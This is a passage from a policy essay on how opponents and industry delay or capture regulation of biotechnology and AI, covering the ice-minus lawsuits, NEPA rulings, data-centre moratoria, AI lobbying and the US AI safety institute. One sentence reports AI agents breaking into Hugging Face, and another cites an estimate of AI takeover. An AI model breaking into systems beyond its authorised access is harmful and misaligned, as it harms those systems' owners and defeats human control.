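In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the halt on the Berkeley experiment and lifted the wider one. The court identified a real gap in NIH's review. NIH had named the spread of engineered organisms as a hazard in 1976, but the only record that it had considered this danger for the Berkeley experiment was one sentence, which a reviewer had copied almost word for word from the scientists' application. The reviewer expected few bacteria to travel and survive, and did not discuss what the survivors might do. The judges also cited a warning that NIH had potentially conflicting interests because it both funded and regulated genetic engineering.

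Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but criticised the plaintiffs for never raising their objections with NIH, which he thought would probably have responded. He warned against "delaying tactics by those who fear and oppose scientific progress". His colleagues replied that people should not lose access to the courts because they had not read the government's daily bulletin. Still, opponents who want a better assessment gain by asking for it early, so waiting until the agency has finished is a clue that they want delay.

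Lindow spent two more years on research and outside reviews before regulators approved a test for August 1986, according to EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment*. By then the dispute had moved to Tulelake, the small farming town near the test site. The Los Angeles Times' *The Worries Build Over the Release of Bacteria Altered in the Laboratory* (1986) describes how some residents feared for their safety and others for the local potato crop. The university postponed the test to reassure residents, some of whom sued.

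Lindow began on 29 April 1987, according to The Scientist's *Release Also Frees Scientist*. That was nearly three years late. The injunction and the extra testing account for a little over two years of the delay, and the dispute in Tulelake for much of the rest.

Advanced Genetic Sciences had started a similar trial five days earlier on a strawberry patch in Brentwood, California, although vandals had uprooted most of the plants. The company was partly to blame for its own delays. In 1985 it had proposed a test in Monterey County without consulting local officials, who blocked it, and in 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined it $13,000 for an unauthorised outdoor test. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reports the company's finding that its altered bacteria prevented frost damage at lower temperatures than the natural kind. A year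 later, none of the disasters some opponents predicted had happened. However, a small trial could not settle Rifkin's main worry, which was about effects over centuries.

### The Supreme Court narrows these challenges

In May 2025 the US Supreme Court made lawsuits like Rifkin's harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A federal board had approved the railway after publishing more than 3,600 pages on its environmental effects. The D.C. Circuit, which had also ruled on ice-minus, threw out the approval because it found that the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the railway would make possible.

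All eight justices who took part reversed that decision, as Howe explains in *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that courts should give agencies "substantial deference" on what a review covers, and that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. He complained that opponents had turned NEPA into "a blunt and haphazard tool" for stopping or slowing construction. The other three justices relied on a narrower argument, that the board had no power to reject a railway because of what others did with its cargo. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* criticises the majority for treating the law mainly as a source of unnecessary friction.

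Rifkin might well have won even under the new rule, because the spread of bacteria from a test plot is an effect of the experiment itself and NIH had prepared no environmental assessment. But a page or two of reasoning about the surviving bacteria might now satisfy a court. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts have extended the ruling to these shorter environmental assessments.

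Agencies usually won NEPA cases. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* found that agencies won about 80% of appeals between 2013 and 2022. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* put the figure at 71% for all of 2025 and 92% after the Supreme Court's ruling, though the latter is based on only about a dozen cases.

Even a case the agency wins can take a long time. *The Procedural Hangover*, a larger Breakthrough Institute study of more than 1,400 cases, found that the median project spent 1 year and 7 months in court. Suppose opponents bring four such cases against a project in succession, and the agency has an 80% chance of winning each. The agency then has only a 41% chance of winning all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and even if it does, the project will have spent more than six years in court. In practice, cases often overlap, and one victory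 may make the next more likely, so this example probably overstates the danger.

Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) argues that the Breakthrough Institute's studies have serious methodological flaws and that their conclusions go beyond the data. Resources for the Future's *Most renewable projects overcome lawsuits and move through federal review faster* found that wind and solar projects that faced lawsuits took about as long to start operating as those that did not. But a university scientist on a three-year grant has less room to wait than an energy company, which may be able to arrange finance and equipment during a lawsuit.

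### A budget clause that stops the paperwork

A developer that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first applies to the FDA. The trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has reversed this default for one kind of trial by adding a clause, known as a rider, to the annual law that funds the FDA.

Under the rider, the FDA may not spend money to acknowledge an application for research in which scientists intentionally create or modify a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. The law treats the application as if it had never arrived, so the 30-day review period never starts. The FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports that the House's fiscal year 2027 funding bill includes the restriction again, as section 734.

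The rider has stronger democratic backing than most obstacles to research, because an elected legislature adopted it and many other countries have similar laws. But it also prevents FDA staff from examining an applicant's evidence or explaining which safety tests are missing, so an applicant has no way to improve a rejected proposal. The rider also blocks trials of mitochondrial donation, which replaces the faulty mitochondria in a woman's egg or embryo so that her children do not inherit a serious disease. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own. Britain legalised this treatment in 2015, and doctors there reported in 2025 that eight children had been born after it.

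The rider expires with each year's funding, but it is easy to renew. It is a few lines in a large bill that Congress must pass to keep several agencies open, so few members will risk the whole bill over it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

### The balloon that never flew

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. At Harvard, David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned an experiment called SCoPEx to learn how reflective particles behave in the stratosphere. They would release a small quantity from a balloon and measure the plume. Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee for the experiment in 2019.

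The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. It complained that nobody had consulted the Saami and feared that the promise of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

The advisory committee recommended suspending the flights until it could consider the results of public engagement in Sweden that included Indigenous people. Keutsch's research group said it fully supported this. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. In late 2023, the researchers told the committee that they intended to suspend the project (SCoPEx Advisory Committee, 2024). Harvard announced the project's end in March 2024, ten years after the scientists first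 conceived the experiment, as Frumkin and Peng reported in Harvard's student newspaper.

Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Campaigners agreed, and Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) credits years of international pressure. A former chair of the advisory committee writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that the research team decided to cancel. These accounts are compatible, because opposition can lead a team to give up a project that no one has formally rejected.

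The committee also had to design its review process while using it. Its final framework covered engineering safety, finances, legal issues, scientific merit and engagement with society, which took up much of the committee's time, according to Scientific American. Committee members argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, a 2024 article in *Science*, that setting standard or central rules in advance could reduce such tensions. Some of the delay may therefore have come from the lack of an established procedure rather than from opponents abusing one.

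Harvard could have met the Saami complaint about consultation by talking to people before choosing a launch date. But a safer balloon would not have reduced the fear that research would make geoengineering more acceptable. Although that fear may be reasonable, it is an objection to the whole field, and an advisory committee for a single experiment was a poor place to settle it.

### Local halts on data centres

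Local governments in the United States can delay AI infrastructure because they control land use. A county or city typically stops accepting applications for new data centres for a fixed period while it revises its rules. Unlike the proposed federal moratorium, a local pause affects building only within that county or city.

Such halts spread quickly in 2026. Chang (2026) reported in June, in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, that local governments had adopted more than 300 moratoria and bans since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026. By October the number was nearly 500, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, so the increase shows the pace only roughly.

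State governments have been more hesitant than local ones. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found in June that state bills were struggling to pass while towns and councils were succeeding. In August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but governors and state legislators were reluctant to follow New York's example, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

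Opponents of data centres mostly give local reasons: demand for water and power, higher electricity bills, pollution, and tax breaks that drain public budgets. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, lists all of these and adds that the promised economic benefits rarely materialise. Residents have good standing to object because they will live beside the building and may pay for it, and land-use law exists partly to protect them. But the guide's purpose, as stated in its subtitle, includes "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data centres, and it describes the whole expansion as a corporate power grab. Someone who shares that view may still object to a data centre after its local harms are reduced.

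Much less is known about outcomes. The national totals combine temporary halts with permanent bans, and they do not show how many halts have ended or what happened to the proposed buildings. Chang reports that communities used the halts to reassess their policies and negotiate benefits. *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026) gives officials a checklist for doing this.

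The effect on AI development is probably small so far. The United States has roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 500 is a little over 1%, and a company can often build elsewhere. The percentage understates the obstacle if the halts are concentrated where companies want to build. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that the halts are mainly in metropolitan areas, although more new facilities are going to rural areas.

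Local opposition may matter more now that federal lawsuits are harder to win. Dobkin (2025), in *NEPA Narrowed*, expects the Supreme Court's ruling to shift litigation risk towards state and local law rather than remove it.

### Did the delay improve the project?

A delay improves a project if it leads to a safer design, better evidence or fairer treatment of the people affected, but not if the researchers just run out of money or patience while the plan stays the same. A good first check is to compare the proposal before and after the delay. The clearest safety improvement to the ice-minus trial, the cut from six sites to one, came from NIH's own review before anyone sued. The lawsuit added two years of environmental research. Whether that research was worth the wait depends on whether it changed the design or gave regulators information they could not have gotten in a few months.

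Objectors also differ in how they respond to new evidence. Rifkin went on to oppose field tests by three other companies and wanted a worldwide moratorium on releasing altered bacteria. Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund also wanted stronger regulation, but she thought regulators could assess the risks case by case. Good data from a developer might have satisfied her, but probably not Rifkin.

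Some benefits of a dispute appear only in later projects. After the ice-minus dispute, one biotechnology company met regulators before applying for permits, asked them to help design its trials and held town meetings near the sites. Two other companies won EPA approval for field tests within about a year of the first release. This suggests that the objections did more than exhaust developers, since later projects did not all face the same fight. But some investors may have left the field, and looking only at successful applications misses the experiments that nobody proposed.

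SCoPEx looks more like a case of exhaustion than of capture. The project ended without a finding that the equipment flight was dangerous, and the researchers never tested a revised plan. The committee's advice on consulting communities early could still benefit another team if that team were then able to fly.

Officials could judge whether a data centre moratorium worked by comparing the permits they granted before and after it. Lower water use, quieter equipment or a contract that protects residents from higher bills would suggest that it did. A fair comparison would also include similar places that never paused, because companies may have improved their designs anyway. Repeated extensions without new rules would suggest that the moratorium was meant to make the developer leave.

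## In AI, is capture by opponents or by industry the greater danger?

Opponents of data centres have won halts in hundreds of communities without capturing an oversight body. The United States has no licensing body for frontier models, so the claim that opponents would capture one is a prediction. Researchers have already looked for industry capture, which does not require a licensing body because companies can gain from weak rules or from none.

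### Ball's prediction

In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 article in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, AI policy analyst Dean Ball explained how opponents might take over an AI regulator. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to certify to a new Frontier Model Division that the models were reasonably safe.

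Ball assumes that AI will probably threaten the incomes of organised professions such as doctors, lawyers and teachers over 10 to 20 years. Ball also assumes that regulators respond to political pressure, which may come from those professions or from politicians who need their support.

He then imagines working at the new division, whose purpose is to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-designed bioweapon. If a catastrophe happened, the FBI and the state's attorney general would take over much of the work. Otherwise, the staff would have little to do except file certificates and would want to prove that their agency was useful.

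Meanwhile, some parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and others choose private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils and lay off staff. The teachers' unions, which are among the most powerful groups in Californian politics, demand action. The AI tutors probably run on the same general-purpose models that the division oversees, so legislators ask the division for its expertise. They want to know whether the tutors are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum and whether a child could use one to learn how to make a bomb.

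The division has no authority over schooling, but it holds the developers' safety certificates. Experts disagree about what counts as reasonable safety, so the division can find fault with a certificate, demand the company's records or press for a lawsuit. Grateful legislators then give it more staff and wider powers. Ball added that the division could decide how much computing power would bring a fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further) under the law. He saw nothing to stop it from setting a special threshold for education or legal services.

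This would be capture by opponents, even though the unions would not object to AI in general. They would be using worries about catastrophe to protect jobs, much as dairy producers used worries about fraud to hold back margarine.

### Testing the steps

Ball's assumption that AI will clash with organised workers already looks sound. Sanders wrote demands on behalf of workers into his data centre bill, although he did so openly and did not need to capture an agency. But some professionals may welcome AI, since a doctor who can see more patients with its help, for example, has less reason to fight it.

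Regulators respond to political pressure, and others besides unions would apply it. Parents who relied on an AI tutor would object to losing it, much as livestock farmers resisted licences for vets. The AI companies would object too, and they have far more money for politics than in 2024. Ball's example is most convincing in a state with strong unions and before many families use the product.

Events have most weakened the idea of an idle agency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, a body responsible for dangerous models would have had plenty to investigate. A busy agency can still expand into other fields, but it would not need to expand to justify its existence.

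Ball is right that power over a general-purpose model can affect everything people do with it. However, the division in his example could not block a model. To stop an AI tutor, it would have had to convince a court that the underlying model posed a catastrophic risk. A lower threshold would have brought more developers under the safety rules, but would not have let the division decide what a tutor taught. The main danger would have been legal costs, because a small company can run out of money defending itself against a weak case.

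The argument is much stronger against Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill, which would require companies to get final approval before releasing advanced AI. Officials who wanted to please a union could then withhold approval without first winning in court.

Nobody has tested Ball's prediction. Legislators removed the division from SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

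### Would a modest regulator prevent a harsher one?

One reader who shared Ball's worries replied that California might need a modest regulator anyway. If a scandal broke, such as a teacher using AI to cover up the abuse of pupils, an existing agency would probably make a small concession to be seen to respond. Without an agency, politicians would write a new law during the panic, and the reader expected that law to be broader and worse, with the same bad incentives.

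Ball's main concern about acting early is that a society may get stuck with its first rules. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours in 2025. For example, early rules might suppress open-source AI, which could prove a useful check on the power of a few large companies. He thought governments could take small steps but should delay ambitious ones until they understood the technology better.

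By then he supported SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, partly because OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason through problems, had convinced him that AI was advancing quickly. He still disliked SB 53's reliance on a computing threshold, but his position had moved closer to his reader's. California enacted the bill in September 2025.

Events since then only partly support the reader's argument. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban after a summer of AI incidents, when there was no federal regulator to respond, which is roughly what the reader feared. But California's modest law was already in force and did not prevent the proposal. A federal law might have done more.

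### What experts say about industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, and asked how AI companies influenced American policy. These were the most common answers:

| Method of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
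| Funding or otherwise influencing academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The prestige of technology companies and their leaders | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

A company can set the agenda without asking for a particular vote. If it persuades a legislator that the main issue is an arms race with China, the legislator may oppose safety rules without further lobbying. One expert also said that some government posts depend on outside funding, which companies can supply. Foundations that fear an AI catastrophe could presumably fund these posts too.

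Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, although people in public debate often treat this as the main meaning of capture. One of the three doubted that this practice mattered much, because a competitor that can afford a billion-dollar training run can also afford to comply with regulations.

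Interviews are a good way to learn about influence that leaves no public record, but they cannot show how common it is or whether it changed a law. The researchers chose some of the experts through personal referrals and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Even so, most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though they were interviewed before the companies began spending heavily on elections.

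### What a count of news stories can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had built while discussing the subject.

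The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The most common justification for industry's position, found in 16% of all the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

Deciding what counted as capture was also difficult. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on.

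Several of the 27 mechanisms are not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. A company that ignores copyright law or exaggerates what its product can do may deserve punishment, but doing so does not in itself give it influence over a regulator. The list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much of it occurs or whether the mechanisms affect regulation.

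Some individual cases reveal more than the totals. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser and shareholder at the French AI company Mistral. Wei and colleagues report that he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Accusations of capture often lack this kind of evidence of industry intent and action.

Both studies looked only for influence by industry. They therefore cannot show whether opponents of AI have more influence or less.

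### Following the money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology company. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations had spent $20 million in one quarter earlier in the year.

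In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Spending totals do not show what the companies asked for. Anthropic backs a campaign for stronger safeguards, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund one for lighter regulation.

The two campaigns fought each other in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which Brockman supports, wants light national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wants tighter rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats.

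Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and a few rich individuals to political groups before the election. The centre, which campaigns for limits on political spending, treats this as one industry's effort to buy influence, but the total includes money from both Anthropic and people who oppose the rules Anthropic wants. The money behind Public First disproves the stronger claim Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action made to POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

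The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The industry's groups then became more cautious. In late October, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, who lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

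Spending records show that AI companies and their investors can pay for access on a scale few others can match, and that much of the money on the safety side also comes from an AI company. They do not show that the money changed any policy. The Senate's 2025 vote on state AI laws showed that the industry's allies do not always get their way in Congress.

### Did safety advocates take over the federal institute?

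The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study and test advanced models. In the 2024 National Review article *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, Paul Winfree accused the institute of being captured by industry and employing people with "apocalyptic" views. Winfree had worked on budget policy in the first Trump administration.

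As evidence of industry capture, he noted that technology companies had asked Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis. He thought they might use it to hold back competitors. As evidence of extreme views, he cited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher on the institute's staff, who had estimated a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that left most people dead.

Both accusations can be true, since bootleggers and Baptists can support the same agency. But Winfree identified no decision that either group had distorted, and the institute had no power to block a model's release. Christiano's estimate is alarming, but it implies that he thought a takeover was unlikely. He has since supported a conditional pause, which does not commit him to opposing AI whatever the evidence.

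Winfree's stronger objection was that Congress had never authorised the institute. A test of capture based on a body's legal purpose is hard to apply when no statute sets out that purpose.

If safety advocates did control the institute, they soon lost control of it. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis away from safety, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026. By then the administration had asked companies to submit new models for voluntary review, but it did not require testing.

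The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

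These changes make industry capture easier to hide, because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's findings with what the government does. They do not prove that industry has captured the centre, because President Trump openly favours rapid AI development and a president may change an agency's priorities. Unlike the empty ethics board that delayed IVF research, a weak centre does not delay anyone, because AI companies can release models without its approval.

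### The accusations against Anthropic

In September 2026 a memo accusing effective altruists of building an "AI-doom pipeline" circulated in the White House. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to make charity do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump wrote the memo. The adviser named Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the movement's network, and pointed out that the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had once led a philanthropy concerned with AI safety.

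Dario Amodei says he is not a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei has said she does not identify with the term. Their denials do not establish how much the movement has influenced the company. But the memo, as Curi and Caputo describe it, is about connections between people and does not show that they control a government body. White House officials had advised against a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Amodei's allies had captured the administration.

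Hostility to effective altruism extends beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous. Other critics complain instead that companies use talk of safety to improve their image. Birhane and colleagues list this as a capture mechanism, which they call "ethics washing".

Anthropic is difficult to classify because it both warns about AI and sells it. If it gained control of a regulator, that would count as industry capture, even if its leaders were sincere. One way to judge its influence would be to see whom the resulting rules restrained. A rule that delayed Anthropic's own next model would be harder to explain as self-interest than one that only its smaller competitors struggled to meet. But a rule that delayed everyone could still help Anthropic if its current model was ahead.

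### Crying "capture" to defeat regulation

A company can oppose a proposed rule by warning that a rival will capture the regulator. This sounds better than saying the rule would cost it money, and it appeals to people who distrust large companies. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some such accusations, particularly those that serve the accuser's interests.

An investor in small AI companies has a financial reason to call licensing a plot by large ones, but the accusation may still be right, because expensive licences could protect large companies. A sensible reply is to offer a version of the rule that fixes the alleged problem, such as an exemption for small developers. Critics who are worried about capture should prefer the new version, so those who reject every version probably object to regulation itself.

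It also helps to check what people said before they had money at stake, and whether they apply the same standard to their allies. Safety advocates deserve the same scrutiny, because they can dismiss a regulator as captured whenever it approves a model, just as companies can whenever it rejects one.

### The greater danger at present

For frontier AI in the United States, the evidence now points to industry as the greater danger, mainly because companies benefit when the government does nothing. They can keep developing and releasing models while a post stays vacant, a test stays voluntary or a bill fails to pass. Opponents would first have to win a law giving an agency power over AI models and then gain control of that agency. Companies also have more money, and they know things about their models that officials do not.

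The evidence for industry influence is much stronger than the evidence for capture. Nobody has shown that an American AI regulator repeatedly departed from its legal purpose because of the companies it oversaw, partly because there has been so little AI regulation. Weak federal rules may reflect the views of an elected president rather than capture. There is not yet even a good candidate for a case in which opponents captured an AI oversight body.

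A licensing law could quickly make capture by opponents the greater danger. If companies needed approval for each model, a vacancy at the agency or a slow review would stop them, so the neglect that now helps industry would help opponents instead. Opponents could also draw on public support. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their local area. Under such a law, Ball's prediction would deserve much more weight, especially if the agency began to refuse models that passed its published tests, or cited catastrophic risk when it restricted an AI tutor.

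The case against industry would be stronger with evidence that officials had, for example, hidden a failed safety test after a company complained, or repeatedly excused one company from rules they enforced against others. Such favours would be easier to detect if the federal centre published its results again.

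## Can existing regulators do the job, or is a new body needed?

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three bills that would each create a new regulator for frontier AI. The alternative is to rely on existing agencies, such as the FDA for medicine. Americans had a similar argument about human biotechnology two decades earlier, and some feared that opponents of the technology would end up running a new regulator.

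### A moratorium on cloning for research

In 2001 President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics to advise him on the ethics of new medical technology, and chose Leon Kass, a prominent critic of cloning, to lead it. In July 2002 the council's report *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* made recommendations on human cloning to produce a child and on human cloning to produce an embryo that scientists would destroy to obtain its stem cells.

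All 17 members who stated a view wanted to ban the first kind of cloning permanently. Seven wanted to allow research using the second kind under regulation, seven wanted to ban it and three wanted a moratorium. The seven who preferred a ban joined the three in recommending a four-year moratorium, for a majority of ten. An eighteenth member missed most meetings and took no position, according to CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*.

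Seven of the ten votes for a temporary halt came from members who would have preferred a permanent one. If the council had later had to vote on lifting the moratorium, those seven would have needed only two of the other three to keep it in force. The council avoided this problem by recommending that the moratorium lapse after four years if Congress did nothing.

The majority hoped that a permanent national agency would emerge before then. It argued that scientists would have little reason to help design a regulator if they could already do the research. The minority wanted the research to start promptly under a regulator that would license each project, track every cloned embryo and let none develop beyond 14 days. To "prevent capture by special interests", they proposed that scientists, doctors and industry representatives share control with lawyers, clergy and members of the public. But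 they also suggested that the president might appoint the board, which would have given a president who opposed the research an easy way to stop it.

Congress adopted neither plan. Francis Fukuyama, a political economist on the council, had voted for the moratorium although he did not oppose cloning for research in itself. He thought a four-year pause would not seriously slow the science, and that the country would need at least that long to set up a good regulator. In *Human biomedicine and the problem of governance* (Fukuyama, 2005), he complained that nobody had even begun to design one.

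### Fukuyama and Furger's agency

In 2006 Fukuyama and Franco Furger, a Swiss technology consultant, published a 400-page plan for such an agency. Fukuyama called the FDA a "gold standard" for drugs and medical devices, and thought some American regulation excessive. But the FDA did not regulate the practice of medicine, so it left fertility clinics largely alone, and it could judge only whether a product was safe and effective. NIH could consider ethics, but only in government-funded research.

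The new agency described in Reason's *Medievalizing Biotech Regulation* would oversee fertility treatment, embryonic stem cell research and cloning for research. It would put children's health first and favour treating disease over enhancing healthy people. The plan would ban cloning to produce children, inherited genetic changes and patents on human embryos. The president would appoint the commissioners, and a board of patients, fertility doctors, scientists and biotechnology companies would advise them.

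In *Beyond Bioethics* (The American Interest, 2006), Fukuyama blamed the deadlock over stem cells on organised groups on both sides, with scientists and patient groups wanting no restrictions and anti-abortion groups wanting no research that harmed embryos. He believed most Americans were somewhere in between, so he and Furger proposed consulting randomly chosen citizens, who would discuss the issues online. Susannah Baruch, of a genetics policy centre at Fukuyama's university, replied that people in the centre's research had not wanted the government to regulate these matters at all.

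In 2005 Fukuyama had also argued that Congress and the courts should settle the most divisive questions, such as the moral status of embryos, before any regulator took over the routine ones. This would have made the agency less worth capturing. The 2006 plan did not fully follow that advice, because it left the agency to regulate cloning for research, an issue that had split his own council three ways.

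### Would opponents of enhancement have run it?

Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, predicted this kind of trouble in 2002, when he and Fukuyama debated the future of human biotechnology in *Clone Wars* on Reason's website. Judging by Bush's council, Stock said, many potential regulators would be "less moderate than Fukuyama" and quite willing to restrict people's choices. *Biotech Tyranny* (2002), part of the same debate, argues that existing agencies already covered safety and misuse, and that Fukuyama had admitted this.

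Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, thought Fukuyama's proposed agency would be dangerous even if nobody captured it. He called it a way for Fukuyama "to impose his moral choices on other people", and pointed out that American governments had forcibly sterilised about 66,000 people under earlier laws on reproduction. He saw no harm from biotechnology that would justify a new regulator, but he did not praise the FDA either.

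James Hughes supported enhancement from the political left and wanted more regulation than Bailey did. In *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (2009), he called for vigorous, independent regulators that would judge whether enhancements were safe and effective and otherwise leave people to choose their own goals. He also accused Kass of having "stacked" the council with conservatives.

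The council's votes only partly support that accusation, since as many members wanted to allow the research as to ban it. Even Reason's *Split Decision*, which attacked the moratorium, praised Kass for allowing some diversity of opinion. Hughes also overstated the result when he wrote that the council had recommended criminalising the use of embryos in research. The majority proposed a four-year moratorium on research using cloned embryos and would not have restricted research on embryos from fertility clinics. Still, Stock was right to worry about appointments, as the choice of members for the fetal tissue board later showed.

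Fukuyama and Furger modelled their agency on Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which Fukuyama credited with putting Britain ahead in stem cell research. Bailey disagreed, quoting Alison Murdoch, the head of a fertility clinic in Newcastle, who said regulation made her work look as if it had "barbed wire around it". Yet the same clinic later got the HFEA's permission for mitochondrial donation, the treatment for inherited disease that American law blocks.

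The United States never created a new agency for heritable editing. Congress stopped it through the FDA's budget. The FDA's narrow mandate did not protect the research from opponents, because they could go to Congress. Britain's regulator had a broader mandate and slower procedures, but it could consider and approve an application.

### What existing regulators can do about AI

Many American agencies already regulate uses of AI. The FDA reviews medical devices that contain it, and the federal road safety agency can order recalls of faulty self-driving cars. These agencies know their industries, and decades of court cases have settled much of what they may do. Each also has limited reach. In Dean Ball's example, teachers' unions want to stop AI tutors. Education officials who sided with the unions could not block a medical tool built on the same model.

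Dividing oversight of AI among several regulators makes it much less likely that opponents could halt every use at once. Suppose that ten regulators each oversee a tenth of AI's uses, and each has an independent 10% chance of being captured by opponents. The chance that opponents capture at least one is 65%, but the chance that they capture all ten is only 1 in 10 billion. If a single regulator with the same weakness oversaw every use, there would be a 10% chance of a total halt. On average, opponents would block a tenth of AI's uses in both cases.

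That advantage assumes that a product doesn't need the consent of all ten regulators and that each regulator is captured independently. If a product does need all ten, it has only a 35% chance of avoiding a captured regulator, so dividing power makes matters worse. And a president who appointed the heads of all ten agencies might change them all at once.

The main weakness of relying on existing agencies is that none oversees the training of general-purpose models. Soon after the 2023 open letter called for a pause, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that no federal or state body had clear legal authority to order one. It gave the example of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects the public from deceptive or unfair business practices and unfair methods of competition. A pause would have required the FTC to stop companies from competing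 to build better AI, and then to let them all restart together.

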